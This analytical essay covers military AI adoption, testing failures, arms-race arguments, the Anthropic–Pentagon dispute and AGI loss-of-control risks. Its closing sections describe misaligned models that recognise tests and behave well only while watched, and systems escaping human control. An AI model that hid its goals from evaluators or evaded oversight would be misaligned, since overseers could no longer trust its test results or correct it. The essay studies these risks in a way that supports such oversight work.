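The same record looks very poor when measured by shots instead of encounters. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate made a large share of Patriot's shots wrongful. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, those mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of its engagements. A realistic test of the war the Army expected could therefore have been very misleading about the share of Patriot's shots that would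 hit friendly aircraft in the actual war.

A test that reproduced the crowded sky and the interfering radars might have found Patriot's failures much sooner, because they weren't purely random. But testers have to think of the right conditions, and an enemy will look for conditions they overlooked. An enemy who learns how to cause a failure that happens by accident once in a million encounters may be able to cause it every time. Steckler recalls that US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

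Repairs can also introduce faults. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles began to make evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they crashed more often. A weapon that has passed its tests may therefore have to repeat many of them after a software update.

One of Patriot's weaknesses was the electronic system the coalition relied on to identify friendly aircraft. It sends an aircraft a coded radio signal and waits for the correct reply. The system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

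Hot gas damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986. Because those flights returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident, called this the "normalization of deviance." An air force can make the same mistake with near misses. If ten friendly planes escape a wrongful attack, commanders may conclude that their safeguards work, when the planes escaped only by luck.

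When armed forces blame the operator, a fault in the machine can go unfixed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had readied the launchers, arguing that he could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a similar reaction after the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

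### Eight bottlenecks in the American military

An army may be slow to adopt a weapon because it doubts the weapon, or because it is slow to change anything. The US Army, for example, spent twelve years replacing its fitness test, even though no weapon was involved. Only delays caused by doubts about a weapon support the non-deployment claim.

Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks in the adoption of military AI, using autonomous drones as his main example. One can separate caution from bureaucracy by asking whether a delay would remain if everyone knew the drone was safe and reliable. Factories would still need batteries, and Congress would still argue about money, but the military could skip most of the tests. The third column below shows the answer for each of his examples, and the last summarises what he expects in a war against an equal power such as China.

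| Bottleneck | Example | Caution about the weapon? | In a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Vision models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Partly | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Rarely | Gives way once the costs become obvious |
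| Bureaucratic processes | A programme meant to field thousands of drones delivered hundreds by its deadline | Rarely | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of an ageing drone | Sometimes | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese parts | No | The hardest shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed helicopter flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 | Yes | Shorter tests, with some minimum standard |
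| Integration | Units receive drones without instructions on how to fight with them | Partly | Remains difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Yes | Faster decisions, but people probably keep their authority |

Of the things that hold systems back, only testing and oversight mainly reflect caution about what the weapon might do. Steckler himself wants to modernise both without removing them. Some political resistance also reflects such caution. In 2018, for example, Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, though they worried more about what military AI might do to other people than about whether it would obey its owner.

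An observer can mistake the other delays for restraint. If the United States has few autonomous drones because it can't make enough motors, a new factory will end the delay even if nobody has changed their mind about the risk. Bureaucracy can also keep a bad system in use. The Army went on pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, although some units had stopped taking the drones to war. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for persisting with the programme.

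Steckler's forecast complicates the non-deployment claim, because a shortage of Chinese-made parts may be more likely than a long testing programme to continue once a major war starts. Still, he expects commanders to reject equipment that puts their own forces at unacceptable risk, and to favour cheaper, less capable drones over autonomous ones that aren't ready. His study is based on interviews and his own experience, mostly in one country's military, so it identifies plausible causes of delay but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

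### Caution under pressure

Ukraine can now test and approve uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, down from one or two years before 2022. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about equipment failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Testing at the front is sensible for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because a failure usually wastes one drone and combat exposes faults that no testing range can reproduce. It would be reckless for a system whose first serious failure could sink a friendly ship, and Ukraine does seem to be more careful with more autonomous systems. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous functions became more widely available. Steckler says this is because people still outperform the software and mistakes by a fully autonomous system would matter more.

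Armed forces do not always reject equipment that endangers their own side, and they have accepted weapons that killed their own people. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing the plane, and the Air Force lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, marines had to fight with early M-16 rifles that often failed. But leaders could count the bombers they lost and decide whether the raids were still worth it, which they could not do with a weapon whose first failure might start another war.

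Armed forces can also become less cautious without a major war. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its operational testing office. Two former directors of the office warned that troops might receive new equipment that fails when they most need it. Fear of China may have contributed to the cuts, but so may a belief that the office was wasteful. The military's interest in reliable weapons did not prevent them.

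### The weapon that Nixon gave up

In November 1969, after a government review of more than six months, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons. He warned of "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The decision was unilateral, according to the State Department's history of the period. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research, although the Soviet Union had made no matching promise.

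Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons is the best historical evidence that a state can give up a dangerous weapon while a rival remains free to build it. But two premises of the arms-race argument were weak in this case. Biological weapons offered little military advantage, since they take days to make soldiers ill and may spread disease back to the army that released them. Falling behind was also tolerable, because the United States could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

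The Soviet Union faced the same dangers from biological weapons but kept developing them. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans had hidden their own programme rather than ended it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

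American restraint therefore did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and an accident that killed Soviet citizens did not end the Soviet programme. This supports the point that a few willing states are enough to keep a risky weapon in existence. But the Soviet programme did not restart an arms race with the United States. The Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in 1984 but did not resume production of biological weapons. The Soviet arsenal also brought no visible military advantage.

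A government would find most military AI harder to give up than the biological weapons Nixon renounced in 1969, because software that finds targets or guides drones is useful every day of a war. Nixon's example fits better where the effects of a system are hard to confine, as with a cyber weapon that copies itself and that its owner can't recall. A state could renounce weapons of that kind and keep its other military AI. A state giving up a weapon would also need another way to defend itself. The United States still had its nuclear arsenal in 1969, while Ukraine has no comparable substitute for its drones.

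## "If we do not, they will" as a reason to deploy

President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union went on building them. Some supporters of military AI expect the same to happen to a country that holds back on autonomous weapons. They therefore rely on the race justification, the claim that a state ought to deploy because its rival will. The argument needs three premises:

1. The rival will deploy whatever the state does.
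2. The rival's lead would do more harm than accidents with the state's own system.
3. Deploying reduces the harm from that lead.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on them, and if George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams doubted that this settles what George should do, because it gives too little weight to George's own convictions. But by taking the job, George would at least keep the zealous chemist out of the laboratory. A state that deploys a drone swarm doesn't remove its rival's swarm, so it needs some further reason to think that its own weapon makes the rival's less harmful.

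Let D be the harm a state suffers if its rival has the weapon and it doesn't, and r the share of that harm that its own weapon would prevent. The rival deploys with probability q₀ if the state holds back and q₁ if the state deploys. The state's weapon causes an accident with probability p, and the accident does H of harm to everyone, including foreigners. Deploying then does less harm on average than holding back when:

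(q₀ − q₁ × (1 − r)) × D > p × H

If the rival is certain to deploy either way, this simplifies to r × D > p × H. Suppose D is 20, r is 75 percent, p is 10 percent and H is 100. Deploying prevents 15 units of expected harm and causes 10, so the race justification succeeds. If the accident would also do 100 units of harm to foreign civilians, deploying causes 20 units of expected harm and the justification fails, though a government that ignored those civilians would still deploy.

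The case for deploying also depends on how the rival reacts. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of deploying whatever the state does, the state's deployment prevents 10.5 units of harm, just enough to justify it. If the state's deployment makes the rival certain to deploy, it prevents only 9 units, which is too little.

These calculations compare the weapon with having nothing. A safer version might prevent almost as much harm, in which case the argument supports the safer version. Some opponents of autonomous weapons reject this kind of calculation altogether, because they think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, regardless of the results.

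### Which uses meet all three premises

The answers below are rough judgments about a state that faces a capable enemy.

| Use | Will the rival deploy anyway? | Is its lead worse than the accidents? | Does deploying reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic guns against drones over a closed airbase | Yes, attack drones are in wide use | Yes, if friendly aircraft stay away | Yes, the guns shoot the drones down |
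| Terminal guidance for drones under heavy jamming | Yes, both sides in Ukraine use it | Yes, for a country under invasion | Yes, more drones reach the invader |
| Software that lists fixed targets in minutes | Probably | No, a depot can wait for a review | Hardly, since the rival's software runs just as fast |
| Uncrewed boats that return fire in a disputed strait | Uncertain | Doubtful, since an accident could start a war | Doubtful, since two such fleets could set each other off |
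| AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself | Unlikely, judging by what most nuclear states say | No | No, if existing forces already deter an attack |

The airbase guns and terminal guidance pass, and both directly stop or weaken an attack. The guns counter the rival's drones rather than match a weapon it has. The case for using target-list software is stronger against mobile launchers than against fixed sites. The boats and the nuclear system fail, largely because an accident with either could start a war.

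Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. It balances the risk of delay against the risk of use fairly well, because officials compare the two for a particular weapon and can find that using it is riskier. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh both risks, officials must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo still leaves room for mistakes, because the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and someone has to decide whether a software update counts as one.

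### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth had already settled that question for AI in general in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 to the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told officials they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

Hegseth's memo doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean the absence of misalignment, but Hegseth also complains about "ideological 'tuning'" of models, so he may have had political bias partly in mind. He has a point on any reading, because an army that waited for a perfect system would never deploy anything. But that point doesn't help an official decide how much imperfection to accept.

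The memo covers very different uses. One of its seven lead projects gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will use them for paperwork. Another develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Staff can redo a travel form that a chatbot gets wrong, but a planning agent that misreads a warning could help start a war. Hegseth doesn't estimate the danger in either case or the harm from being late, and a single comparison of the two is unlikely to be right for both uses.

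Hegseth's instructions put the sentence into practice. He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy, but he doesn't ask them to count failures as well.

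The memo also describes the United States as ahead. If so, it has some time for testing. Suppose its lead over China is nine months, the middle of Undersecretary Emil Michael's estimate, and the Pentagon tests every model for three months before using it. The tests would overlap with the development of the next model, so the delay would stay at three months, and the military would still have a six-month lead. This generously assumes that China fields its models as soon as they are ready.

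### Deterrence and the case for deploying

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues that autonomous weapons can prevent a war. In his 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, he imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that overwhelms American and Taiwanese forces, and said that large numbers of cheap, intelligent weapons could deter China from invading. He wants American allies to be like porcupines that no one wants to step on.

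A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a government gains 50 if it invades and wins, and loses 100 if it invades and fails. It expects to benefit only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If the defender's drones reduce that chance from 75 to 60 percent, the government does not invade, and the drones have prevented a war without firing. If they reduce it from 95 to 80 percent, the government still invades. Whether a modest military advantage prevents a war therefore depends on how likely the attacker already thought it was to win.

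Deterrence is the best answer the race justification has to George's problem, because a weapon can make the rival's weapons less harmful without destroying them. But the rival has to believe the weapon works, even though it can't inspect the software, and a bad accident in peacetime might convince it otherwise. Timing is another difficulty, because a government that expects its chance of winning to fall next year has a reason to attack sooner.

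Luckey also objects to the idea that simpler weapons are morally better. He points out that a landmine can't tell a school bus from a tank, while a smarter weapon might. That is a good argument for replacing landmines, but a weaker one for fielding the smarter weapon before anyone has checked whether it can tell the difference. Luckey's company sells autonomous weapons, and he now also leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Its report is due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk.

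Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Michael believes the department has historically used too little AI. In February 2026 he told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing not to defend itself. He was defending the right to keep an option open, which a government can do without using that option. An army that has never studied autonomous weapons will also be slow to defend itself against them.

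Some defenders add that a lead is less dangerous when a careful country holds it. President Trump made this contrast in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), writing that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, a Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one. But the argument weakens with every safeguard the United States drops to keep the lead.

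### Safety thresholds and short leads

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of a race lowers safety standards. Engineers who build dangerous systems usually start from a limit on acceptable risk. In civil aviation, for example, regulators require manufacturers to show that a failure that would bring down an airliner will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Under a race argument, officials set the deployment date first and then accept whatever risk remains.

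Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for part of this. They say both have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify looser limits, and have replaced established engineering terms with vague ones. They call this "safety revisionism". The January memo, which appeared about nine months after their paper, fits this description well because no limit exists against which to measure "imperfect alignment".

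A safety threshold needn't be the same for every weapon. Ukraine would have been foolish to apply an aviation standard and reject guidance software that fails half the time when jamming defeats most of its pilots. The US military has long used a standard, MIL-STD-882, that sorts hazards by severity and probability and requires more senior officials to accept the more serious risks. A system that could sink a friendly ship would rank far higher on that scale than an expendable drone that misses. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models to meet requirements of this kind before they enter military use, and the Ukrainian case is not evidence against that.

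In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing AI safety rules that slow it down. He argues that a technological lead won't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He adds that good rules often speed up innovation and that deregulation makes every country less safe.

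Those percentages come from tests of commercial models, so they are a poor guide to who would win a battle. A short lead could also be decisive if a war started during it. Still, Abiri's point weakens the premise that a rival's lead would be worse than an accident. If China gained a six-month advantage and no war broke out, the United States might lose very little, whereas deaths from an accident could not be reversed. His claim about innovation is harder to apply to weapons, because a clear rule may attract investors to a civilian market, but an army has no such market.

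### Whether talk of a race fulfils itself

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing. People who think they are in a race may cut corners on safety, stop talking to researchers in the other country and treat potential partners as rivals, and their fear can then start a real race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that governments and researchers describe AI as a shared challenge instead.

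Calling military AI a race can affect US policy even if China doesn't react. In his memo, Hegseth calls it a race and gives this as the reason to remove barriers and accept risk. But he may have chosen the word to justify a policy he already wanted, so the memo doesn't show how much the idea of a race influenced that policy.

The effect on rivals is harder to prove. China's 2019 defence white paper complained about American technology and ambitions, and American officials reacted to aircraft in a parade. Both sides seem to pay at least as much attention to weapons and programmes as to slogans. An official who reads "speed wins" in an American memo may well worry more, but the budget request for drones would probably have worried him already.

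Defenders of racing reply that rivals arm for their own reasons. Russia needs drones for its war in Ukraine and would build them even if no American official ever spoke of a race. The Soviet biological weapons programme is another example. Both cases refute the idea that race talk alone creates the competition, but they don't show that it makes no difference. In the worked example of Richardson's model, rivalry accounted for most of each state's arms.

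The race justification requires a rival that would deploy the same kind of risky system, on the same scale and about as soon, if the state held back. A rival with its own motives is not enough. Russia wants drones that survive jamming because of its war, but we can't infer from this whether it would put an AI system in charge of a fleet, or whether American deployment would make that more likely.

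### Anthropic's two limits

A government can't deploy a system that nobody will supply, so a company that distrusts its own product might stop a risky use. Anthropic tried this in 2026. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military already used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth's January memo required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. In February he demanded that Anthropic drop its limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help with research on making them reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted neither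 mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If both men meant what they said, their disagreement was mainly about who decides when a weapon is ready, rather than about any current weapon.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally applied the label in March under two laws. Officials normally reserve it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

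OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal respected much the same limits. OpenAI's published wording allows the software to be used for all lawful purposes but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is narrower than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon writes its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. As further protections, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone, and would keep control of its own safety software.

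### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law had its own route for a challenge, and it got opposite answers:

| | California district court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
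| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish the company for its public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against this label | Label stays in force for Defense Department work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

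The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

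The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm asks what this would mean for a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise describes a tool the government could now use against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

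On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials, who argue that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

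### What a refusal can achieve

A supplier's position is much closer to George's than a state's is. If it refuses the work, a less careful company may get it instead. Google let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, and Maven continued with Palantir's software. OpenAI replaced Anthropic even faster, at least on paper.

Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. The military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which suggests it couldn't switch models immediately. By 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". So Anthropic may have made the military spend months replacing Claude, but the refusal didn't prevent any use that another company was willing to support.

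Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which suggests investors expected it to manage without the Pentagon. A small defence contractor with one customer could not risk losing that customer's business.

Michael's case against the company is serious. In the CNBC interview, he complained that its terms excluded battle management and weapons development, a broader exclusion than the two limits in Amodei's statement. He asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" A commander needs to know that software will work during an operation, and voters never chose Amodei to decide what their army may do. But a supplier may know the faults of its product better than the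 customer does. If an engine maker said its engine was unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force would want to hear why before it looked for another supplier.

The Pentagon's decision is also hard to reconcile with the claim that "speed wins". It gave up a model that its own staff relied on in a war because it wanted more control over its suppliers. It accepted some delay in exchange for a system it trusted more, which people who argue for longer testing also want it to do.

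### What Memorandum 11 requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, after the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic but before the court rulings. The memorandum turned several of the Pentagon's demands into policy for all national security agencies.

The memorandum requires agencies to test the AI they adopt and make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a controllable system as one whose operation people can monitor and correct. This is a stricter aim than accepting imperfect alignment, and it comes from a higher authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum level for any of the four qualities. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what counts as a pass.

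Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off their software in a dispute. It also removes a possible safeguard, because a developer that discovered a model in military use had begun to pursue the wrong goals could warn the government but couldn't shut the model down. The rule might also conflict with OpenAI's control of its own safety software, if that software can block a military request.

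As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to these policies, and the rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for urgent operations for example, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A single refusal would not obviously count as a repeated pattern, but keeping the same limits through several negotiations might well count.

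The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Under a law Congress passed in December 2024, it is still US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

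### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. As of 2 December, there was no reliable public report of a revised directive. It may have been revised in secret, since the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and the memorandum called for its own classified annex. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what a revision changed, and the 2023 text, with its definitions and senior reviews, remains the latest public version.

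The order requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials who want looser rules a regular chance to push for them. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole software-driven kill chain, since a drone may be only its last part. That could bring some target-list software under review for the first time. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, warns that the update could radically change the American approach.

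A looser directive could also weaken the limit in OpenAI's contract, because that limit applies only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says its agreement ties the military to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes wouldn't matter. The company has published only parts of the contract, and a court would have to decide whether the full text supports that reading.

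## From weapons to AI that could escape human control

The systems used in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine did narrow jobs, and nobody feared that they would resist being switched off. Some people extend the arms-race reply to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which would far exceed people at almost every intellectual task. They predict that states will deploy such systems even if the systems may be misaligned. They most fear loss of control, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes as people losing the ability to meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it acts in ways they never intended.

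Evidence about weapons only partly supports this prediction. With advanced general AI, the harm may fall on whoever deploys it and may be irreversible. The fault may also stay hidden if the system behaves well in tests.

### Harm to the state that deploys

In Gaza and Minab, targeting errors mostly killed civilians on the other side, so the armed forces responsible lost little. An AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it as much as any other.

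In the two-state game, a state that would lose 20 by falling behind (D) and 100 in a disaster (L) accepted any risk up to 20 percent. If L rises to 1,000, the limit falls to 2 percent. The harm a state would itself suffer is therefore a strong reason for restraint, as long as D stays the same.

But D may rise too, because a country whose rival has superintelligence might have to obey that rival, which is far worse than fielding drones two years late. If D is 500 and L is 1,000, the state accepts a risk of up to 50 percent, far more than it accepted for the drones. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were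 falling behind. A leader who considered defeat as bad as extinction would accept any risk short of certainty.

Roussel and colleagues compare the same two fears in their model of superintelligence. They set the value of a safe victory at 1, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed 1. Both governments pause out of self-interest if they think that harm is large enough, and both race if they think it is small and neither is far ahead. In between, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

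In this model, leaders' decisions depend on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, citing a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a few heads of government and company executives will make the decision, and their views may be quite different from the public's.

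Biological weapons are probably the closest match among weapons to AI that could escape human control, since an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. The United States gave them up and the Soviet Union did not, so a weapon's danger to its owner can lead to restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Armed forces and their suppliers often become careful only after an accident, as with Patriot and Maven. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe this way, so it has to take precautions beforehand.

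A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If each new generation of AI carried a 5 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten generations without one. By then, many leaders might regard the danger as disproved. Rendall and colleagues see this complacency in nuclear policy, where governments behave as if deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far.

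When harm would be irreversible, a careful leader has good reason to wait, but a careless one loses the chance to learn caution from accidents. Smaller failures can still serve as warnings, but only if people recognise them as early signs of something worse.

### Faults that tests don't reveal

A missile that fails a test usually has a fault, and it doesn't perform better because engineers are watching. An AI system that pursues its own goals might have a reason to perform better when watched, as Carlsmith warned. Companies train many models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the results its trainers want. Rendall and colleagues explain that trainers learn little from this about why the model produces those results. Models with very different goals can behave the same way in training and differently afterwards. Leading models can also often recognise tests,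 and they sometimes change their behaviour in response.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that officials give a new system a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and that 95 percent of aligned systems pass the safety test. If only 10 percent of misaligned systems pass, then the chance that a system which passed is misaligned is:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6 percent

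If a misaligned system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it passes as often as an aligned one, so the chance that a system that passes is misaligned remains 20 percent. An official who accepts a risk of up to 10 percent should then refuse to deploy the system. But if the official still trusts the test, he thinks the risk is 2.6 percent and approves the system.

Ordinary use can reveal some of these faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes giving some staff a model that could work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need to be able to pause a model or roll it back.

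That approach works if the fault appears while people can still correct it. It also depends on how fast they respond, because software can do a great deal in half an hour. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

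An official who trusts a misleading test makes an honest mistake, whereas the arms-race reply is about leaders who suspect the danger. Competition connects the two cases, because a government in a hurry will spend less time on trials that might expose a fault. Leaders also have less excuse for trusting a good test result now that there is published evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, and some leaders may become more cautious as a result. In the example, an official who learns that the test is worthless returns to an estimate of 20 percent and refuses.

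### The most optimistic leader

Experts disagree widely about how likely misalignment is, and leaders will too. Suppose five leaders could each deploy the same system, and each would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. They estimate the risk at 2, 8, 15, 25 and 40 percent. The average estimate is 18 percent, which is above the limit they all share, but the two leaders with estimates below 10 percent would still deploy the system.

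Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse." When any leader can act alone, the least cautious one determines the outcome. This can happen even if all five leaders are equally afraid of a disaster and none feels pressure from a rival. Leaders who underestimate the danger are the most likely to act, so the first system deployed may well come from someone who has misjudged the risk.

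The number of possible deployers matters a great deal. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no realistic chance of reaching AGI, since only a few companies and states can pay for the largest data centres. Better algorithms may eventually allow others to catch up using cheaper hardware.

A single actor can also make everyone safer. If one country learned how to align advanced AI and published the method, its rivals would have a selfish reason to use it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

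### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman answer such proposals by accepting their assumptions and working out what follows. Advocates of a race to superintelligence have to assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival.

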